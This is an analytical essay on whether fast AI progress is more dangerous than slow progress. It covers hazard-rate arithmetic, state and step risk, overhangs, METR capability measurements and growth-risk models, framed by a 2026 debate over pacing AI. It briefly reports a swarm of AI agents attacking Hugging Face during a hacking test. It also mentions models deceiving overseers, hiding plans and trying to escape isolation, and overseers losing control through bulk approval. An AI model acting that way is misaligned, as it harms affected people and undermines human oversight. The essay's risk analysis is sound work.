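# Whether Fast AI Progress Is More Dangerous Than Slow Progress, and What to Assume About Superintelligence Before There Is Evidence

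## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Researchers and policymakers who worry about advanced AI often argue that the faster it improves, the more likely people are to lose control of it or die because of it. Critics answer that speed matters only if AI systems more capable than today's are dangerous, and that nobody has shown they are.

The argument reached the front pages in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in favour of pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *Sam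 Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported the same day that Altman, of OpenAI, and Musk backed the call. President Donald Trump did not back it, insisting that AI would bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*) and calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm. China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering" (TechRadar, *Pacing The Frontier*).

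Everyone in this dispute was talking about systems that did not yet exist. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were real, but they did little lasting damage. Amodei feared a later swarm with greater abilities and the same bad behaviour, so he was assuming that the behaviour would persist as abilities grew. Trump and Huang were assuming that later systems would stay harmless, or at least manageable. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) attributes this kind of disagreement mainly to sincere differences in underlying assumptions. He rejects the popular explanation that each camp follows its own financial interest, since many of the worried have given up fortunes and the unworried also want to survive.

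### Two questions and how they connect

People disagree about whether faster growth in AI capabilities raises the probability of catastrophe. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic argument that it does: "Safety progress takes time." If capabilities outrun safety work, people will eventually build a system they cannot handle. There is also a serious argument that faster growth can reduce risk. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), points out that the world already contains risky technologies, and that further development can lower the danger from them by bringing technical solutions sooner and making societies rich enough to pay for safety. It concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The paper is about technology in general, so how far its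 result applies to AI is debatable.

The other question is what to presume about superintelligence before anyone has observed one. The answer to the practical question depends on it. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence is dangerous. Suppose that if it is dangerous, a rushed development ends in catastrophe with probability *f*, and a slow one with the smaller probability *s*. Rushing then adds *p* × (*f* − *s*) to the probability of catastrophe. If *f* is 50 percent and *s* is 30 percent, to use invented figures, rushing adds 10 percentage points of risk for someone who sets *p* at one half, but only 0.2 points for someone who sets it at 1 percent. These two people agree about how haste affects a dangerous project but still disagree sharply about whether to slow down. The formula also leaves out catastrophes from other sources that AI might prevent, which give a person who puts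 *p* near zero a reason to go faster.

A sceptic's position can also depend on an unstated assumption about speed. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that people have always let new technology in and dealt with the problems as they arose, and will do the same with AI. He objects that this works only if capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The newsletter post *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026) likewise attributes much of the disagreement over pacing to different expectations about how fast capabilities would grow if nobody intervened.

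### What the words mean

*Superintelligence* is AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Such a system could outdo the leading mathematicians, drug chemists and trial lawyers at their own work, and nearly everyone else at theirs. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. Other writers require more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adopts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) require AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", and Nielsen adds the ability to act in the physical world. A definition that includes overwhelming power settles part of the argument about danger in advance and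 describes a system that is probably further off, while the less demanding definition leaves open whether a superintelligence could overpower anybody.

*Catastrophe* means human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. Examples are a plague that kills everyone and a world in which AI systems run the armies and power stations and nobody can ever switch them off. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would not count by itself, because people could recover from it. Some authors use looser definitions. Nielsen uses "xrisk", short for existential risk, to cover events that might kill hundreds of millions and leave the rest alive, so his statements about risk are not exactly comparable with those of stricter writers.

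A superintelligence is *benign* if it would cause no catastrophe when built and used with ordinary care. For example, a system that designs medicines for decades, while its engineers find and repair its faults much as they do with aircraft, is benign even if it puts every chemist out of work. A perfectly obedient system may still not be benign. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence for an airborne virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. If ordinary safeguards cannot keep such a person from getting such help, the system is not benign, even though it has no hostile aims of its own. A system that becomes safe only after twenty years of special research is not benign either, because that research goes beyond ordinary care.

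*Safety research* is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, or that estimates how likely they are to cause it. Training a model not to deceive its users is safety research, and so is testing whether a model tries to escape from an isolated computer. Much of the field is called alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intended.

A *prior* is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence in question. For example, a doctor who knows that one in a hundred patients of a certain kind has a disease starts at 1 percent before looking at the blood test. Superintelligence has no earlier cases to count, which is why its prior is so hard to set. A prior of exactly zero is a mistake on any subject, because no evidence can change it. The blog post *Thinking long-term, vast and slow* gives the example of a person who assigns demons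 a probability of zero and so has to go on denying they exist even as an army of them marches past.

A *null hypothesis* is the claim that stands in a test until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. In a drug trial, it is usually that the drug does nothing, and the manufacturer has to produce results good enough to overturn it. People often confuse the null hypothesis with the prior, which is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence. A regulator can keep "the drug does nothing" as the null hypothesis while privately thinking that the drug probably works. For superintelligence, the choice of null hypothesis determines whether the people who want to build it or the people who want to stop them have to produce the evidence.

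### How risk adds up over time

Comparing the dangers of fast and slow progress means comparing risk over time, which is usually measured with the hazard rate. This is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens at a given moment, if it has not happened already. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability that the catastrophe happens during that period is 1 − e^(−*H*), where e ≈ 2.718.

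If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard *H* is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. The difference is small over one year but grows with time. After ten years at the same rate, *H* is 1.2, and the formula gives a probability of about 70 percent, whereas adding the monthly hazards would give an impossible 120 percent.

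*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an earlier version of the economists' paper, uses the same arithmetic to draw a conclusion about the very long run. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard over all future years is finite. A constant hazard rate, however small, adds up without limit and makes catastrophe certain eventually, but the total can stay finite if the rate shrinks over time. If the hazard is 0.12 in the first year and halves every year after that, the total is 0.24, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 79 percent.

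### State risk and step risk

Whether delay helps depends on the source of the risk. Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes that a few mentions of the distinction predate the book's publication.

State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A family living on a flood plain runs roughly twice the risk in two years that it runs in one, and can reduce that risk by moving out sooner. The standard global example is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites an estimate of only about one in a million per century for a strike that would end or permanently ruin civilisation.

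Step risk comes from moving to a new level of capability, however long the world then stays there. A hip operation carries this kind of risk. The danger lies in the anaesthetic and the surgery, and it does not grow with the years the patient spends walking on the new hip. A 5 percent risk of death during the operation adds about 0.05 to the patient's cumulative hazard all at once. Delaying the operation does not change that figure unless someone uses the time to make the operation safer. As also argued on the EA Forum, step risk therefore creates no presumption for or against waiting, and the right choice depends on the particular case.

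Writers on the subject usually class superintelligence as a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* explains why. Soon after the first such system appears, it either causes a catastrophe or, if it is safe, becomes powerful enough to remove the other threats. Delay then gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to war, pandemics and other threats that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. I would not treat this classification as settled.

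It assumes that the danger ends once the first system turns out well. But Nielsen's cultist would be as much of a threat in the tenth year of superintelligence as in the first, which makes the threat a state risk. The same technology could easily bring both kinds of risk.

### From 1965 to 2026

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* developed the idea at book length and distinguished slow, moderate and fast takeoffs. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*. Bostrom also judged the ongoing "state risks" of a world without advanced AI to be low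 compared with the one-time "step risk" of creating it, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The companies carried on, and Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense then, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Philosophers were also disputing the intelligence explosion itself. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argued that it rests on assumptions about growth that lack support. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, as *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported. One of the signers, Leo Gao of OpenAI,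 compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### The order of the steps

"Fast" can mean several things, each of which would add risk in a different way, so judging the claim starts with defining the word. The next question is whether going faster raises or lowers total risk once the risks of waiting are included. The answer depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, so it is necessary to check whether the case for slowing down simply assumes its conclusion. If the danger has to be estimated separately, that means choosing a null hypothesis, setting a starting probability without direct evidence, and revising it based on what existing AI systems do. Deciding how to act also requires weighing the harm from delay against the harm from haste, before turning to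 a real proposal such as Amodei's.

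## State which kind of speed is meant and how it would add risk

The claim that faster AI progress is more dangerous can refer to four kinds of speed. *Early arrival* means that superintelligence comes sooner, say in 2030 rather than 2045. A *short takeoff* means that less time passes between AI with roughly human-level research ability and superintelligence. *Large jumps* mean that each new system improves more on the last, as when a company whose best model could manage an afternoon's programming next releases one that can run a year-long project. A *widening gap* means that capability grows faster than safety research, so engineers understand less and less of what their systems can do.

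Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a similar gap as the capability of AI systems minus the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap grows whenever capability rises faster than control, but they warn that this growth does not prove that control is inadequate. A bridge that can bear 100 tonnes is still safe if its load doubles from 10 tonnes to 20, while an overloaded bridge is unsafe even if its load stays the same. Neither capability nor control has an agreed scale, so for now the gap is only a concept and cannot be calculated.

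### An early start can give a slower takeoff

These kinds of speed often go together, but they don't have to. Here are two invented timelines.

| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches human-level research ability | 2028 | 2044 |
| Superintelligence arrives | 2036 | 2045 |
| Length of the takeoff | 8 years | 1 year |
| New models during the takeoff | 16 | 2 |
| Average share of the distance each model covers | about 6 percent | 50 percent |

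In the early start, a human-level system needs so much computing power that every improvement must wait for new chip factories. In the late start, nobody finds the crucial method until 2044, when cheap chips are everywhere and the new systems can spread across all of them at once. Someone who fears early arrival should prefer the late start, while someone who fears a short takeoff or large jumps should prefer the early one.

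Which timeline has the wider gap depends on when safety research is productive. If researchers begin in 2026 and solve two safety problems a year, regardless of which systems they can study, they will have solved 20 by the time superintelligence arrives in the early-start timeline and 38 in the late-start one. If they instead solve one a year until human-level AI exists and five a year afterwards, because they can then experiment on the systems that matter, the totals are 42 and 23. On that second assumption, a policy that only postponed the starting date could leave the world less prepared.

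### The argument in premises

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* puts the case in a general form. AI may bring very rapid change, and people need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response. If events move so fast that people have no real part in them, the future will probably be bad by human standards. A version that separates the routes to catastrophe runs as follows:

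1. To avoid a catastrophe from superintelligence, people must first do safety research, learn from smaller accidents, set up laws and institutions, and keep watch over important decisions.
2. All of this takes time.
3. Faster AI progress leaves less time for it.
4. Nothing else makes up for the lost time.
5. Therefore faster AI progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

Many critics deny premise 1's assumption that superintelligence is dangerous without preparation. People who accept it disagree mainly about premise 4.

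AI Impacts also lists doubts about the whole approach. Deliberate steering may have had little to do with civilisation's survival so far, and the argument seems to apply to a wide range of technologies, many of which turned out fine. Electricity, for example, also changed daily life quickly. The natural reply is that premise 1 identifies which technologies to worry about, because people could repair most of the damage from faulty wiring but cannot repair extinction. But the argument then depends even more heavily on premise 1.

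### Safety research

Adding people speeds up only some research. Suppose a team trains a model for three months and needs the result before it can design the next experiment. Ten such experiments take at least thirty months, even with ten times as many researchers.

AI may do much of the work, however. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow, so he puts great weight on automating their work. He adds that automated researchers will need time too. How much they need depends on how much of the work can't be sped up. For example, a safety project might need eight months of thinking and programming and two months of waiting for models to train. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 months instead of 10, which is about 3.6 times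 as fast. If capability research speeds up fivefold in the meantime, safety research falls further behind it despite moving faster than before.

Capability research also involves waiting, and it is not obvious whether AI will speed it up more than safety research. I suspect it will, because researchers can quickly test whether a model has become better at programming but have no comparable test for whether it has stopped deceiving its overseers.

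Another objection, described in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), is that safety work is best done just before the dangerous system exists, so the right strategy might be to get as close as possible to dangerous AI and then stop. This view has some merit, because researchers cannot study how a model hides its plans until a model can make and hide them. If the view is right, early arrival does little harm to safety research, but a short takeoff does a great deal, because it removes the most productive years.

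### Lessons from accidents

A *warning shot* is a failure that does real harm, but which people survive and can learn from. In a 2021 report quoted by AI Impacts, Carlsmith argued that if highly capable systems follow soon after the first serious warning shots, the evidence will have less time to influence research and decisions. For example, if an AI agent empties a company's bank accounts in March and investigators don't find the cause until December, the developer might release two stronger models with the same fault before it can learn from the failure.

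Large jumps can be even worse, because they can remove warning shots altogether. A warning shot requires a system strong enough to do serious damage but too weak to do irreparable damage. A developer who goes straight from a clumsy assistant to a superintelligence never has such a system to learn from.

AI can also help people detect and respond to risks. Agents might shorten the investigation of the bank accident by searching the records and finding the fault within a day, but customers and executives would still have to agree to withdraw a profitable product.

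Lessons from one system also may not carry over to the next. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI company Conjecture, argues that something safe in GPT-3 may be unsafe in GPT-4, and that there is no good theory for predicting which things will change. Where that is true, more time between accidents helps less than it seems to, and small steps between systems help more, because a fix is more likely to work on a system that differs only slightly from the one the engineers studied.

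### Laws and institutions

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI technology is advancing faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating and governing it. A recent example shows that this lag can arise even when everybody cooperates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed what Anthropic had reported about the danger of AI doing its own research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, which is quick for an outside review but slow for an early warning if capabilities double in a few months.

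The best objection is that institutions often act only under pressure. Grace gives the example of February 2020, when many people changed their minds quickly as evidence about the new coronavirus poured in. If legislators will ignore AI until it alarms them, ten extra quiet years may produce no laws. A slow takeoff with visible effects would help, because it would leave a long interval *after* the alarm. Pressure does not guarantee good decisions, though. Carlsmith worries that badly designed restraint could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

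### Decisions that move too quickly for people

AI Impacts compares human control to stopping a car. The car keeps moving while the driver reacts, so even with perfect brakes it will hit an obstacle that is too close. Suppose a network engineer has to approve changes that AI agents propose, and she can read ten an hour. If the agents propose a thousand an hour, she must either hold up the business or approve them in bulk, and a business with competitors will tend to choose bulk approval. She then no longer decides which changes are made, even though nobody has seized control from her.

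This route depends on how fast AI systems act, which AI Impacts lists separately from how fast people develop them. A superintelligence that arrived in 2060 after a thirty-year takeoff would still think faster than its overseers. Slower progress therefore helps only indirectly, by giving people time to choose which decisions to keep for themselves and to build controls that work as fast as the AI does.

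People already leave many fast decisions to machines without losing control of anything important. Anti-lock brakes act before the driver can, but the driver still chooses where to go. Similarly, other AI systems could monitor the engineer's agents and pass her only the ten proposals that matter. But this works only if the monitoring systems are trustworthy, and finding out whether they are requires safety research, which is subject to the delays already described.

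### Grace's case for buying time

In 2022 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, noticed that people who feared extinction from AI rarely considered trying to slow it down. They called that hopeless, although some of them had spent about 15 years on the hugely ambitious project of designing a perfectly safe superintelligence. She thought the first guess about whether to slow AI research should be a strong "probably". She used "slowing down" to mean reducing the overall pace, moving people from riskier projects to safer ones, or halting a category of work until people were highly confident it was safe.

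Grace argues that even a short delay can be valuable. A year of delay gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that time has to go to something useful for the delay to be worthwhile. Relations between governments may improve in that year, and public opinion may shift enough to extend the delay. She thinks people wrongly treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

She also rejects the idea that valuable technology is unstoppable. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone has pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement between countries. Sometimes small obstacles are enough to delay a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn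 it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that restraint is possible, and the vaccine case shows that it can lead to many deaths.

Grace does not claim to have settled the matter. She lists several ways speed might be safer, though she thinks each could go either way. If developers build what they can as soon as they can, progress may be smoother, which makes it harder for one group to get far ahead and gives people a more accurate idea of what AI can do. If only so much slowing down is possible, it may be better to save it for later. And if something like the money available for hardware limits progress, pushing ahead now may force it to slow down afterwards.

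### The overhang argument

An *overhang* is unused means of progress that would allow a sudden jump later. The usual example is idle computing power, but unexploited research ideas and undiscovered abilities in existing models also count. People who worry about overhangs argue that slowing AI today may only make later progress more abrupt. They would accept early arrival in return for a longer takeoff and smaller jumps.

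The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the argument while defending his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. Critics said this work had made AI more useful and so sped up dangerous progress. He replied that without it people would have underestimated AI for longer, and that capabilities would have grown faster and more abruptly once they realised their mistake.

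Christiano also roughly estimated that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI only half a year closer, because chip production, investment and the training of new researchers all take time. The world would then lose a year now and get half a year back later, which improves safety on balance only if a later year is worth more than twice as much for safety as a present one. In general, if each year lost now returns *r* years later, and a later year is worth *v* times as much as a present one, speeding up helps only when *r* × *v* is greater than 1. By 2023 Christiano thought faster progress was probably harmful on balance, but he saw the overhang as a reason to think it less harmful than it looked.

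Conjecture replied that there is no clear line between removing an overhang and advancing AI. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique a few years before it became widely known. AI companies then trained their models to reason this way, which made them significantly more capable. While few people knew about the technique, there was an overhang, and progress was slower because of it.

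That is a good point about the drawbacks of removing an overhang. Conjecture's other point, that a small gain early on an exponential curve brings disaster significantly closer, needs a further assumption. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it once by 10 percent. Capability then reaches any given level only about seven weeks sooner, however far off that level is. If the discovery instead attracts investment and raises the *growth rate* by 10 percent, capability reaches a level ten years away about eleven months early. The disagreement is partly about which of these cases better describes a typical advance.

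Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence, dispute the hardware part of the argument. This is the claim that if the smartest AI always needs a large share of the world's computing power, no breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of copies. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the book's website, they object that one such AI might discover better algorithms and chip designs that make room for a thousand more. They think there is plenty of room for improvement, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human being uses about as much power as a large light bulb. Also, if training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, the end of training frees the hardware to run a great many copies, and racing ahead doesn't prevent that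 kind of overhang.

They add that alignment requires serial effort, which building more AI systems sooner does not provide. They are less convincing when they bring up Sam Altman, who used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This is a fair criticism of Altman, since new hardware creates a hardware overhang, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

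The size of the overhang a slowdown creates depends on what it restricts. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If governments banned large training runs for two years and algorithms kept improving at that rate, the same chips would provide eight times as much effective computing power when the ban ended. If the number of chips had also quadrupled, developers would have 32 times as much. A slowdown that also limited chip production would leave a much smaller overhang. Carlsmith also expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people and less computing power would be available for experiments.

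An overhang also does not have to end in a jump. Carlsmith prefers restraint that continues at each new level of capability to a single pause followed by an unchanged race. A regulator who kept the power to restrain developers could make them use up the 32-fold increase in stages. The overhang argument is therefore strong against a temporary ban on training alone but weak against lasting limits, provided the limits hold and rivals do not ignore them.

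### Whether progress has sped up

Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 are of how fast AI capabilities are improving overall. They are better evidence about early arrival than about the other kinds of speed, because faster improvement means reaching any given level of capability sooner.

The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's original data, published in March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than tripling each year (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. Two years at the faster rate would make horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicted, equal to roughly two extra years of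 progress at the old rate. The post also considers whether the faster rate was temporary. It could soon fall back if, for example, it came mainly from letting models use more computing power on each answer.

Successive models give some idea of the size of the jumps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a METR researcher's forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. At the time, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later and reached about 12 hours, a step that should have taken almost nine months on the old trend. These figures are imprecise. The upper bound of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate itself, even after a revision that narrowed the range, and METR had measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

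Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted later results. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. In that description, reasoning models brought a large one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But the three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no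 acceleration.

Evidence about takeoff is harder to get, since nobody can measure the length of a takeoff before it ends. But people can look for signs that AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, because that feedback would make a takeoff short. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged earlier in 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. He also thought computing power might be getting more expensive. If so, that suggests few chips were idle and the hardware overhang was small at the time.

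METR looked for this feedback inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the company's combined benchmark were growing 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

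AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the finding is less certain than that suggests. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. It concerns well-specified tasks, and the doubling might not extend to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Even so, the finding is direct evidence of the feedback that could make a takeoff short, though it does not show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

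There is no comparable figure for the widening gap. One useful measure would be how a company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of this split before METR had reached any conclusions about it.

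## Work out whether going faster raises or lowers the total risk

Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, but it also shortens the world's exposure to nuclear weapons, engineered plagues and other dangers. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the total is state risk and how much is step risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most developed case that speed can be safer. In December 2024 they wrote that even people who care only about avoiding catastrophe should often welcome technological advances despite the short-term hazards. A year later they were more cautious, and described a growth rate that minimises risk. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they may have to choose between wealth and safety.

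### If all the risk is state risk

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on which technologies exist. Let *A* be the level of technology, δ(*A*) the hazard rate at that level, and *Ȧ* the pace, or the number of levels gained per year. A world that gains *Ȧ* levels a year spends 1/*Ȧ* years at each one, so each level adds δ(*A*)/*Ȧ* to the cumulative hazard. The total for the whole path is

∫ δ(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*.

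The pace appears only in the denominator, so moving faster along the same path cannot raise the total risk, even if that path includes very dangerous technologies.

Suppose a path has three stages of 20 years each, with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year in the first, 1 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the third, after which the danger is over. The cumulative hazard is 0.02 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.26, which gives a 23 percent chance of catastrophe. At double the pace, each stage lasts 10 years, so the cumulative hazard is 0.13 and the chance is 12 percent. Yet someone in year 15 of the fast path faces ten times the hazard of someone in year 15 of the slow one, and could easily conclude that speed was the problem. In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner labelled this point "Illusion of risky growth?"

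Standing still is the worst policy in this model, because a constant hazard rate eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The world may have been safer then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

Almost nobody proposes halting technology for ever, however, and a temporary delay adds much less risk. In the paper's simulation, today's hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year and rising by 2 percent a year, and civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, holding technology at today's level for ten years would lower it by about 0.6 points. A delay that made superintelligence even slightly safer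 could easily make up for that loss.

If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is normally certain in the end, so going faster cannot make it more likely. But going faster can make it come sooner, as the paper acknowledges. A civilisation with a constant hazard rate of 0.01 percent a year lasts 10,000 years on average. If it hurries to a level of technology where the rate is 1 percent a year, it lasts about a century, and most people would care about losing the other 9,900 years.

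### If protection does not speed up too

The result above requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together, including vaccines, treaties and safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by *x*, the world's exposure to technology's dangers. Better policies and tools reduce *x* on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. Exposure after *t* years is (1 + *t*)^(−2), so it falls to a quarter of its initial level after one year and a sixteenth after three.

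If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and the chance of catastrophe is 86 percent. If it grows faster, as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Keeping technology constant, which was fatal in the earlier model, is now the safest of the three paths, with a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, because protection keeps improving.

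AI is probably closer to this counterexample than to the balanced case. A pacing policy is meant to slow capabilities while safety research continues, and legislatures don't pass laws faster just because companies train models faster. But AI systems may do much of the future safety research, in which case slowing their development would slow protection too. The paper does not claim that its general result covers selective slowing. It suggests that encouraging vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than changing the speed of all research.

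### If the step itself is dangerous

An online commenter on Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, brought up Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that destroys civilisation. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner but doesn't add any black balls to the urn.

In the urn picture, each step is equally risky at any pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this as one case of a more general rule, in which the step hazard per year is proportional to *Ȧ*^ζ. Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so it multiplies the total by 2^(ζ−1):

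- If ζ = 1, the total stays the same. The economist Charles Jones assumes this in his "Russian roulette" model of technology, where each new invention is another pull of the trigger.
- If ζ = 2, the total doubles. This might happen if an AI company trained several models at once and the same small safety team had to test them all.
- If ζ = 0.5, the total falls by about 29 percent.

When ζ is above 1, going faster lowers state risk but raises step risk. Suppose that reaching superintelligence in 12 months carries a step hazard of 0.5, that ζ is 2, and that state risk adds 0.5 percent a month. The chance of catastrophe is then 43 percent on the 12-month path, 29 percent on a 35-month path and 48 percent on a 120-month path. The December 2025 version draws the same general conclusion, that the safest growth rate may be finite but is above zero as long as there is any state risk. The passage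 is quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's post about the paper.

Even if the safest pace is above zero, it could be a tenth of today's. To show that AI should go faster, you would need to show that today's pace is below the safest one, which requires estimates of state risk, step risk and ζ. The paper contains no such estimates for AI.

Some commenters on the early draft tried to estimate how much of the risk comes from existing technologies and how much from future ones. One took the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 19 percent chance of man-made existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, removed the parts that depend on technologies not yet invented, and was left with 0.3 to 4 percent. On those figures, stopping growth would remove most of the danger. A reply pointed out that Ord's estimate covers a century and that much of it comes from later inventions.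 If the current hazard rate were 1 percent a century, most of it would come from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles, and stopping growth might reduce it only to 0.8 percent.

These two positions are compatible, because today's hazard can be mostly state risk even if most of the coming century's danger lies in steps nobody has taken yet. That combination favours caution, as a comment under the forum post *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argues. If risk is low now and a period of high risk lies ahead, staying put may be safer than hurrying through that period. For example, if the hazard rate today is 0.01 percent a year and going through the period adds a cumulative hazard of 1, it would take 10,000 years of staying put to accumulate the same hazard.

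### Why richer societies might be safer

In the model with state risk alone, there is no reason to expect the danger ever to pass. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take a possible reason from environmental economics. Pollution may rise while a poor country industrialises, then fall once its people are rich enough to prefer clean air to more goods. A graph of pollution against income is then an upside-down U, known as a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard of catastrophe could follow the same shape.

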